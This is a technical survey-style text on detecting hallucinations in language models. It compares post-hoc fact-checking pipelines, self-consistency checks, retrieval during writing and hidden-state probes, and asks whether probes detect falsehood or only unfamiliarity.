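Most of the probes that score entities in long answers were trained on labels from a slower checker, a language model with web search that reviewed the finished text. Post-hoc checking is therefore both an alternative to early detection and a source of its training data. It can use evidence from outside the model, but it costs much more and makes many mistakes.

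### One sentence through FActScore and SAFE

FActScore is the name of a measure and also of the pipeline that computes it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, designed it for biographies, with Wikipedia as the reference source. The sentence "She died in Paris in 1934" would pass through it in three steps:

1. A language model splits the sentence into "Marie Curie died in Paris" and "Marie Curie died in 1934".
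2. Search software finds the most relevant passages in Wikipedia for each fact.
3. A second language model reads the passages and the fact, followed by the question "True or False?"

The model should reject the first fact and accept the second, so the sentence scores 50%. A single verdict on the whole sentence would hide this difference. In 2023, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

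Human annotators did the same work for about $4 per biography. The best automated versions came within two percentage points of the human scores, but those scores are averages over many biographies, where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. A detector needs to judge single facts correctly, so an accurate average is not enough. ChatGPT judged single facts better than a small Llama model, but it accepted too many false ones and scored its own biographies at 65.1%, compared with the human score of 58.3%. The Llama model, combined with a second test, scored them at 58.7%.

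Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced SAFE in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It uses Google instead of Wikipedia and adds two steps. A model rewrites each fact to make sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with "Marie Curie", and drops facts irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it writes several search queries, such as "Marie Curie place of death", and judges the fact from the results. SAFE's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, Wei and colleagues found SAFE right in 76. SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

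*FactAlign* (2024) repeated the procedure with a Wikipedia search to save money. Across answers, its counts of supported facts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its counts of unsupported facts, which are the ones a detector is supposed to find, correlated at only 0.82.

### What newer pipelines cost and catch

VeriScore, another pipeline from 2024, checks only claims that evidence can settle and skips opinions and advice. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) counted VeriScore's steps for an average answer of 14 sentences. It calls a model 14 times to extract 23 claims, runs 23 searches and calls a model another 23 times to judge the results, taking 104 seconds in total.

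Rajendhran and colleagues' own system searches for each sentence instead of each claim. It then gives the answer and all the search results to a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to list and judge the claims in one pass. This takes 23 seconds. They report a speedup of 6.6 times, but the ratio of their average times is about 4.5. Their system gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different verdict on 18%, and left out 15%.

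*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) leaves simple sentences whole. It maps the entities in a sentence and the stated facts that connect them. If the map is compact, the system judges the sentence as a whole. If the map is spread out or falls into separate parts, the system judges each connection and searches again when it cannot settle one.

They compared several pipelines on answers whose claims people had checked. The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, as the judge. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported sentences that a pipeline accepts and the share of unsupported sentences that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. The accuracy figures are averages over all three test collections, while the cost figures come from the largest one.

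| Pipeline | Model calls per answer | Searches per answer | Sentences that got a verdict | Balanced accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 125 | 94 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 45 | 34 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| FastFact | 23 | 5 | 44.1% | 59.1% |
| ElementCheck | 26 | 21 | 80.9% | 64.8% |

SAFE made the most searches and did little better than guessing. The scoring may be part of the reason, because it had to match each pipeline's rewritten claims to the original sentences. ElementCheck had the best result in the study when it used Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model from 2025. It judged 93.6% of sentences, with a balanced accuracy of 70.4%. The developers made these comparisons themselves.

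The main difficulty is rejecting false sentences. With ten search results per sentence and no second search, GPT-4o-mini accepted 94.5% of the supported sentences but rejected only 16.1% of the unsupported ones. The rejection rate for unsupported sentences fell to 10.9% with twenty results and to 8.9% with passages from full web pages, probably because the extra text was mostly irrelevant. A second search aimed at the parts the first search left unresolved raised the rate to 52.0%, but the model then also rejected 11% of the supported sentences.

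The ElementCheck results aren't comparable with those of a probe that finds 70% of false entities at a 10% false-positive rate, although the probe's look better. People labelled the sentences in the ElementCheck test, whereas the probe's test measures agreement with a language model that searches the web. The comparison does show that post-hoc checking isn't reliable enough to be treated as a gold standard.

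Checking can also cost far more than writing. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compares the cost of generating articles containing misinformation with the cost of having an AI agent check them. The cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, and checking it cost over 20 cents. Searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost on average. Small trained checkers can reduce the non-search cost. In *InFi-Check* (2026), two such models processed a test collection for about $4 each, compared with $24 for GPT-5.

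### Comparing a text with further samples

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks a model's answer without outside evidence. The model answers the same request several more times, and software compares each sentence of the original answer with the new ones. If the model has reliable information about a fact, the answers should agree on it.

One variant uses a small model to estimate the probability that a new version contradicts the sentence. Suppose the model checks "She died in Paris in 1934" against five new biographies of Curie. It gives 0.9 for each of the two that name Passy, 0.3 for each of the two that don't mention the place, and 0.05 for the one that names Paris (invented numbers). The sentence's score is the average, 0.49. Other variants compare word sequences, measure how similar the sentences are, or check whether all versions lead to the same answers to multiple-choice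 questions.

SelfCheckGPT can check every sentence against the same extra biographies, whereas semantic entropy needs separate questions for each claim in long text. But a biography that leaves out a fact provides little evidence about it, and the biographies most often leave out rare details. The method also misses an error that the model repeats in every biography. It works with closed models, but it uses a lot of computation even for a method that checks finished text, about six times as much per fact as HalluCana.

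### Searching while the answer is unfinished

A system can also consult outside evidence before the text is complete. Two designs from 2023 use the model's uncertainty to decide when to search.

FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues described in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, has the model draft its next sentence. If every token in the draft has a probability above a threshold, the sentence stays. Otherwise the draft becomes a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence with the results in its context. The draft may contain the error that the search should correct. For example, a query for "Marie Curie died in Paris" could return pages about her life in Paris. FLARE therefore removes the unlikely tokens from the query or turns them into a question. With GPT-3.5, FLARE answered 51.0% of one set of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 39.4% when the model searched only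 once, before answering.

*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, by Varshney, Yao and colleagues, checks individual concepts instead of whole sentences. After each sentence, the model lists the important names and terms, and the system selects those that contain improbable tokens. For each selected term, the model writes a question, searches the web and answers the question from the results. If the answer contradicts the sentence, the model repairs the sentence before it continues.

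In articles written by GPT-3.5, this procedure detected about 88% of hallucinations and repaired 57.6% of those, reducing the hallucination rate from 47.5% to 14.5%. Detection and repair at those rates would alone reduce it only to about 23% (47.5% × (1 − 0.88 × 0.576)). If all these figures describe comparable text, the rest of the reduction came from later sentences that no longer built on an error.

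Both designs rely on token probabilities, so they miss errors the model makes confidently and also search when the model is only unsure how to phrase something. Huang describes later systems in which a trained component evaluates the search results, or the model learns to produce special tokens that mark when to change strategy. In others, the model searches between reasoning steps. This helps with questions whose second half depends on the answer to the first, but a wrong name found in the first step can direct all later searches to the wrong person.

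A chatbot that searches before answering can still make factual errors. In tests by Min, Krishna and colleagues, the search-based chatbot Perplexity had a FActScore of 71.5%, although it could have copied the right Wikipedia page. Its citations did not show which sentences were accurate either, since 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones had a citation.

Models have improved greatly since then, but they still add claims that their sources don't contain. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard by the company Vectara, where models summarise a supplied document. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, all higher than the 5.6% of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. These rates measure faithfulness to the document, but the same failure can introduce errors into an answer based on correct search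 results. Searching during writing therefore reduces the need for a detector but doesn't remove it.

### Both families on the same answers

For years, researchers used different datasets to test detectors that read a model's internal signals and fact-checkers that search for evidence. A fact-checking dataset usually contains only claims and verdicts, so a detector has no internal signals to read. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, solve this by having a model answer each question during the test. They record its internal signals for the detectors and give the text of the answer to the fact-checkers.

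The experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on six sets of 500 factual questions. A larger Qwen model labelled each answer as accurate or not by comparing it with the reference answer and supporting passages. People who checked 1,602 labels agreed with over 97% of them. The fact-checkers did not receive the reference material and had to search Wikipedia. The AUCs in the table are averages calculated from the separate results for the six sets.

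| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy of the answer | 0.715 | 0.661 |
| SelfCheckGPT, multiple-choice variant | 0.658 | 0.625 |
| MIND, a classifier on hidden states | 0.691 | 0.603 |
| Search, judged by a large language model | 0.618 | 0.684 |
| Search, judged by a small trained classifier | 0.721 | 0.660 |
| Average of token entropy and the large model's verdict | 0.705 | 0.727 |
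| Search first, token entropy if it finds nothing relevant | 0.790 | 0.725 |

Neither family of detectors was consistently better. The best detector was a model-reading one in seven of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and a search-based one in the other five. The comparison included 13 model-reading detectors but only four search-based ones, so the model-reading family had more chances to produce the best score.

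Combining the families helps because they fail on different answers. When one method was wrong, a method from the other family was right 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for a method from the same family. The system in the last row searches first and accepts the result if the evidence clearly supports or contradicts the answer. If it finds no relevant evidence, it uses token entropy. This raised the average AUC over the best single method by about 0.07 for Llama and 0.04 for Qwen. For Qwen, a single method beat every combination on two of the six sets, although Su and colleagues write that combinations consistently do best.

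Two of their examples show why the failures differ. Either Qwen or Llama named the wrong composers for the theme of the television series *S.W.A.T.*, and the fact-checker accepted the answer when its search found no passage about the composer. With a better query, the fact-checker found the correct composer, Barry De Vorzon, and rejected the answer. In the other example, a model correctly answered that Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation and added some history of the band. The uncertainty measure raised a false alarm because the model could have phrased its answer in many ways.

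The results don't carry over directly to long text. The software cut answers off at 30 tokens, about 20 words, and every method gave one verdict per answer, so none had to find a false claim among true ones. The search was also basic, with keyword matching and only three passages of about 100 words. Semantic entropy scored 0.457 for Llama, worse than chance and far below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported, so some of the model-reading methods may not have worked as their developers intended.

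### What the model encodes and what the world contains

An early detector can use only what the model encodes, either directly or in patterns that the detector's training labels associate with errors. Suppose a minister leaves office after a model's training ends. The model will confidently name the old minister, and its hidden states will probably resemble those for a true statement, because the claim was true when the training texts were written. A check of the finished text can catch this error by searching for the current minister.

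Min, Krishna and colleagues tested how much outside evidence helps a language model judge facts. Without evidence, ChatGPT accepted 82.1% of single facts from biographies by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. With passages from Wikipedia, it accepted 47.6%, close to the 42.5% that people accepted. Obeso and colleagues found a related limit in probes. When they applied each model's probe to text from other models, every probe did worse on the larger models' text. They suggest that a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise some true statements by a large one.

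Searching has its own limits. Web pages can be out of date, several may repeat the same mistaken article, and the search finds no page for many true details. Reference sources also contain errors, and Min, Krishna and colleagues examined one case in which Wikipedia contradicted itself.

A check on the finished text also comes too late to affect how the text develops. In the same study, annotators set aside about 14% of InstructGPT's facts and 10% of ChatGPT's as irrelevant to the request. Nearly all of these elaborated on an earlier false statement. For instance, if a biography credits an actress with a film she never appeared in, the next sentence may describe her role in it. An alarm at the film's title could have prevented both sentences, whereas a later check has to find and remove each one. Zhao and colleagues found far fewer such facts in GPT-4o's biographies, so the advantage of an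 early alarm may be smaller for newer models. Visible repairs during writing can still help, as they accounted for more than half of the reduction in errors that Prasad and colleagues achieved.

The table compares the main approaches on these points.

| Approach | Evidence used | Earliest alarm | Extra cost | Errors it tends to miss | Effect on later text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the prompt | Hidden states before the answer | Before the first token | Almost none | Single errors in a mostly true answer | Can only prevent or change the whole answer |
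| Lookahead with a probe | Hidden states of trial passages | Before the token is chosen | About six times the tokens of plain generation in HalluCana | Errors at points where the model is confident | Keeps the rejected branch out |
| Streaming probe | Hidden state of each token | At the false token or soon after | Almost none | False links between real entities, facts that changed after training | Can stop an error from spreading if the system reacts at once |
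| SelfCheckGPT | Further answers from the same model | After the answer and the extra samples | Several more full answers | Errors that the model repeats every time | None |
| Search during writing | Web pages or documents | After a sentence is drafted | A search and a rewrite for each doubtful sentence | Confident errors that trigger no search, errors in the sources | The next sentence builds on the corrected one |
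| Post-hoc pipeline | Web pages or Wikipedia | After the answer | About 20 to 125 model calls per answer, plus searches | Claims lost in splitting, facts the search cannot settle | None, unless the model rewrites the answer |

### A probe that selects what to search for

A cascade uses a test that needs few resources to decide which cases go on to a more resource-intensive one. Here a streaming probe scores every entity, and the system runs searches only to check claims that contain a flagged entity.

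This example uses an answer with 60 claims, five of them false. The probe finds 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the true claims, the rates Obeso and colleagues found on long answers. The search-based checker finds 80% of the errors it examines and wrongly rejects 16% of the true claims, close to the rates of the system that labelled their data. Each claim needs one search, which costs 2.5 cents, the price used in *VEX-Bench*. The calculation assumes that the probe and the checker make independent mistakes.

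| System | Searches | Search cost | False claims caught | True claims rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | $0 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 39% |
| Search for every claim | 60 | $1.50 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 31% |
| Cascade | 9 | $0.23 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 76% |
| Cascade with a lower probe threshold | 21 | $0.53 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 58% |

The last row assumes that, at a lower threshold, the probe finds 90% of the errors and flags 30% of the true claims, which is plausible for an AUC of 0.90. This version catches almost as many errors as searching for every claim, but it needs only about a third of the searches and produces fewer than a third of the false rejections.

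The cascade's main benefit is that the checker receives a higher proportion of false claims. About 39% of the flagged claims are false, compared with 8% of all claims in the answer. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, finds that language models are worth using mainly where errors are common or where a person reviews the alarms. A probe can give the checker a set of claims in which errors are common, even when the original answer is mostly correct.

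It is optimistic to assume that the probe and the checker make independent mistakes. The probe learned from a search-based checker and may share its mistakes, so more false alarms could survive both tests than the table shows. However, in the test with planted errors, the labelling system missed only errors in entities it hadn't picked out. If the probe picks the entities instead, the checker might reject nearly all of the false claims it receives.

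Other designs can also be both cheaper and more accurate than a cascade. *PremiseCheck* (2026) compares several ways to check the comments in scientific peer reviews. Its cascade cost about three quarters as much as sending every comment to GPT-5.5. A system that first breaks each comment into parts cost about half as much and was more accurate than the cascade.

If the probe misses an error, the search won't check it. The probe is especially likely to miss false links between real entities, so an operator might always run a search on certain kinds of claim, such as drug doses, whatever the probe's score. Citations don't need the probe as a filter because, according to *HALLMARK*, simple rule-based tools can check a reference for a fraction of a cent, about a hundredth of what a language model costs.

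Whether the cascade can protect the rest of the answer depends on how it handles the delay while a claim is checked. VeriScore takes 104 seconds to check 23 claims, or about 4.5 seconds per claim. In that time, a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces another 225 tokens. The system can pause at each alarm, which would add about 41 seconds for nine claims, compared with four and a half minutes for all 60. Or it can let the model keep writing and return to the claim if the search contradicts it, which discards up to 225 tokens each time. With an average of 3.7 rejections per answer, going back would waste up to about 17 seconds of writing but avoid most of the waiting.

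## Do the detectors recognise falsehood or only unfamiliarity?

A cascade never runs a search on an error that its probe has missed, so it matters which errors probes tend to miss. That depends on what probes detect in the hidden states, which researchers disagree about.

Hidden states may encode whether a statement is true, at least as far as the training texts taught the model to tell. They may instead encode familiarity, meaning how much the model has learned about a subject or how closely it associates one name with another. A probe that detects only familiarity can still reach a high AUC, because familiar statements are usually true and a model that writes about a subject it hardly knows is often wrong.

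The two accounts make different predictions only for familiar falsehoods and obscure truths.

| Statement | Risk score on the truth account | Risk score on the familiarity account |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and true: "Paris is the capital of France" | Low | Low |
| Familiar and false: "Bats are blind" | High, if the model has also learned the correction | Low |
| Obscure and true: the real birthplace of a minor poet | Low, if the model has learned it | High |
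| Obscure and false: an invented birthplace for the same poet | High, if the model has learned the real one | High |

If the training texts only ever repeated a misconception, a probe would give it a low score on either account.

### Evidence that hidden states encode truth

In an early study, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on the hidden states of two language models to tell true sentences from false ones. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of deception by language models, the network was right 71% of the time, compared with 53% for asking the model directly after showing it five examples.

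Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, examined whether such a probe detects truth or only how probable a text is. They gave Llama 2 models simple statements about cities, translations and numbers. When they plotted the hidden states along the two directions in which they varied most, true and false statements formed separate groups. Some statements contained the word "not", which reverses the usual link between truth and probability. For example, Llama 2 70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", although "France" makes the sentence false. Truth and log probability had a correlation of 0.85 for ordinary statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones. A direction that separates true from false statements in both sets can't simply measure probability.

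Marks and Tegmark also made a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by changing its hidden states. The model therefore uses this information when it judges a statement.

However, Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements that the models were very likely to understand, so the experiments contain no obscure truths. The signal also depended on model size. In the 13-billion-parameter version, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", whereas in the 70-billion-parameter version they separated along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that less capable models may represent something like "close association", as between Beijing and China, which resembles the familiarity account.

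TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, provides some evidence on familiar falsehoods. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to find the internal signals that accompany truthful answers and then strengthened them. According to the survey, this raised a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA from about a third to 65%, so the model must have learned many of the corrections along with the misconceptions. But the researchers found the signals using TruthfulQA questions, so the signals may partly reflect what a typical misconception sounds like.

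A model can also encode a correct answer that it almost never gives. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions for which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but didn't produce it in 1,000 attempts. For 7.2% of questions on average, the model ranked the right answer first but had a very low chance of generating it.

A truth probe detects, at best, what a model has learned to treat as true, so it offers little protection when the model has learned a falsehood as fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models and then applied truth probes. On multiple-choice questions, the probes mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true. They did so less on chat transcripts, possibly because they work less well on that format.

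### Probes that fail on "not"

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) raised the best-known objection to the truth account. It showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, fails on negated ones, as *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" link the same closely associated names, but only the first is true. Training only on affirmative statements does not require a classifier to distinguish truth from association.

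The failure may come from the training data rather than a missing truth signal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a finding that probes trained on affirmative statements mix a general truth direction with a direction that depends on whether the statement is negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two directions.

Negation is only one of several properties that a probe can confuse with truth. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many existing probes respond to how likely an answer is, or to whether it follows the user's instructions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood, particularly on plausible falsehoods. The long answers used to train factuality probes probably contain few negated statements, so their labels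 do little to prevent a probe from confusing negation with truth.

### Known names and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a signal in the hidden states that directly measures familiarity. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Some directions became active when the model recognised an athlete or a film, and others when it did not. Changing these directions altered whether a chat model refused to answer and disrupted the attention that normally carries facts about an entity to the end of the prompt.

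A direction for "known entity" doesn't indicate whether a particular statement about the entity is true, but it would help a probe predict errors. HalluCana's network may have learned something similar, since it did as well with labels based on corpus counts as with labels based on correctness.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests familiar falsehoods directly. The researchers turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 12,293 unfinished sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Llama 3 8B completed 3,506 correctly. For each wrong completion, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. In 1,406 cases the change was larger than the average for correct completions. They called these errors associated, meaning that they depended strongly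 on the name. One example is "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, because he lived and worked there and texts often mention the two together. They called the other 7,381 errors unassociated, such as "Portland" for Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has learned nothing.

The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct completions. Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for the two kinds.

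| Signal in Llama 3 8B | AUC on associated errors | AUC on unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject's Wikipedia article | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Results for Mistral 7B were similar, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.92 at the last token. Page views, shown in the last row of the table, contain no information about what the model wrote, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the hidden states do. On associated errors, page views are useless and the hidden states are not much better.

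A single AUC for all errors would hide this weakness. Unassociated errors make up 84% of the total, so a detector that scored 0.93 on them and 0.69 on the rest would score 0.89 overall.

The contrast comes partly from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They selected the associated errors for their strong dependence on the subject's name, which is also typical of correct answers, so the two groups were bound to look alike inside the model. The AUC of 0.69 isn't clear evidence of a truth signal either. Every associated error depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and a probe could use that difference without detecting falsehood. The experiment also covers only short completions.

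### Wrong, certain and able to answer correctly

Associated errors can still come from missing knowledge. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that models make with high certainty even though they can give the right answer. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again with a different introduction, for example in the voice of a child who needs help with a school project. The model now got some of them wrong.

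An error counted as certain if the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of errors met this standard, depending on the model and on whether certainty was measured by token probability, the gap between the two most likely tokens or semantic entropy. Training models to follow instructions made the problem worse. About 20% of these errors had a first-token probability of at least 50% in the base version of Mistral 7B, compared with at least 90% in the instruction-tuned version.

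In *HACK*, a follow-up, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used more natural prompts and found that models made 9% to 43% of such errors with certainty. Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. Llama 3.1 8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses. With the natural prompts, the three base models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 11% of the questions they could answer. Errors made with certainty therefore affected at most about one such question in 20.

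These errors are evidence against the simplest familiarity account, that hidden states show only how certain the model is. Methods based on certainty did much worse on errors the model made with certainty than on errors in general, while a linear probe did only slightly worse. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues also shifted the hidden states from the average for wrong answers towards the average for right ones. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on trivia questions that the model could otherwise answer, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it couldn't. The hidden states evidently contain some information about the right answer even when the model confidently writes a wrong one.

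Both papers exclude falsehoods that a model has learned as fact, so their results don't show whether a probe would catch a misconception that the model repeats in every attempt.

### From one task or length to another

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested whether probes trained on one task work on others, as they should if hidden states encode truth in a single, general way. Across ten datasets and four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On tasks that need different skills, such as judging whether a film review is positive, they did no better than the model's output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several notions of truth rather than one. The probes of Obeso and colleagues are a partial exception, since they learned from entities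 but also worked on competition mathematics.

Orgad and colleagues also found that the strength of the signal depends on which token is probed. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal is strongest at "Hartford". On trivia questions, a probe for Mistral 7B had an AUC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the last token of the response. Most of the signal was therefore present before the model had written anything, when the probe could detect only how well the model was likely to handle the question. The rise from 0.76 to 0.85 must come from the specific answer.

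Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B on either short trivia answers or long texts. The probes trained on long texts scored less than 0.05 AUC below the trivia-trained probes on trivia, but the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 below them on long texts, and more training questions did not close that gap.

One explanation is that a trivia probe can do well by detecting whether the model is familiar with the subject of the question. A biography has the same subject throughout, so this doesn't help separate a false date from the true ones around it.

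Probes trained on long texts may also owe part of their score to recognising unfamiliar subjects, because the test pools entities from many answers. Suppose half of the entities come from answers about familiar subjects, where 5% are false, and half come from answers about obscure subjects, where 45% are false. A detector that gives a high score to every entity in the second group and a low score to every entity in the first would have an AUC of 0.77, although it can't distinguish false entities from true ones within an answer. The probes score well above that, but an AUC calculated separately within each answer would be a much better measure of how well they recognise individual falsehoods.

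### One model reads another's text

Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters for each of five models, then had each model read the other models' answers and applied its probe. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe was applied to its own model's text. This small drop is some evidence against the popular explanation that probes work because a model's hidden states contain private knowledge of when it is making something up.

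The reading model receives only the words, not any sign in the writer's hidden states that a claim was invented. A probe can therefore work nearly as well without the writer's private knowledge. It might still use that knowledge when available and otherwise rely on what the reading model has learned about the subject. But the demonstrated benefit of private knowledge is at most 0.02 to 0.04, and part of that could come from training the probe on its own model's style.

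The result fits both accounts. The reading model may have learned the correct fact, or the statement may be unfamiliar to it too, since language models share much of their training text. All five probes also learned from the same labelling system and may repeat its mistakes on any model's text.

When a model makes an error despite being able to answer correctly, a second model could even be better at detecting it. In *HACK*, two models' errors of this kind overlapped by only 9% to 16%, even on questions that both could answer. The second model would often be able to answer correctly and would rarely make the same error. Obeso and colleagues don't report results for these errors separately.

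### Real entities, wrongly connected

Every entity in "She died in Paris in 1934" is real. Marie Curie lived in Paris for most of her life, so a model associates her closely with the city. If a probe detects only unfamiliarity, it should give "Paris" a low score, just as it should for "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace. Cheang and colleagues' paper contains a similar mistake. It gives "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as an example of a correct statement, but Obama taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere.

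Errors of relation are hard to assign to a single token. "Obama was born in Chicago" becomes false at "Chicago", while the same claim worded as "Chicago is the birthplace of Obama" becomes false at "Obama". Neither name is false by itself, so a probe can detect the error only once the model has combined both names with the relation between them. Sometimes the false word is a verb. "Marie Curie refused the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" has the right person, year and prize, but "refused" is false because she accepted it.

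Obeso and colleagues name errors of relation, in which real names appear in the wrong place, as the main limitation of detecting entities. Their labels still cover some of these errors. In one legal text, both the labels and the probe flagged "at his residence in San Diego", an invented detail with no clearly false entity. But the results don't separate invented names from misplaced real ones, so the probes' recall on errors of relation is unknown. Cheang and colleagues recommend that future tests report associated and unassociated errors separately, which would provide much of the missing information.

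### What a user would miss or lose

Hidden states seem to contain signals of both falsehood and unfamiliarity, but on short factual statements familiarity explains most of the detectors' performance. Detectors are therefore likely to be least reliable on well-known subjects. In Cheang and colleagues' data, associated errors made up about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects but 29% on the most popular ones.

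In another experiment, they filtered out unfamiliar material by training Llama 3 8B to refuse when it would have made an unassociated error. On new examples, it refused 82% of the unassociated errors, 28% of the associated ones and 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse an associated error than a correct answer. The table applies these rates to 100 questions about the most popular subjects, assuming they hold for those subjects.

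| Answers | Before refusal training | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 37 |
| Associated errors | 14 | 10 |
| Unassociated errors | 34 | 6 |

The share of wrong answers falls from 48% to about 31%. But more than 60% of the remaining errors are now associated ones, which are also the most plausible to a reader. These would include wrongly placing a famous scientist's death in the city where she worked, or crediting a well-known saying to the wrong famous author.

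If the truth account were fully correct, a detector would catch many of these errors, because the training texts usually contain the right fact as well. It would still miss outdated facts and misconceptions that the training texts didn't correct. It would also not flag an obscure truth that the model had learned.

If detectors respond to unfamiliarity rather than falsehood, they would also tend to flag true but obscure details, such as a minor poet's birthplace, the date of a village's founding or a real article that few people have cited. The training labels of Obeso and colleagues could also encourage this, because they treat unconfirmed details as false. If the software deletes everything the detector flags, the answer keeps facts that are easy to find elsewhere but loses the rare ones, which may be what the user wanted. Marking flagged details as unconfirmed would at least let the user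 look them up.
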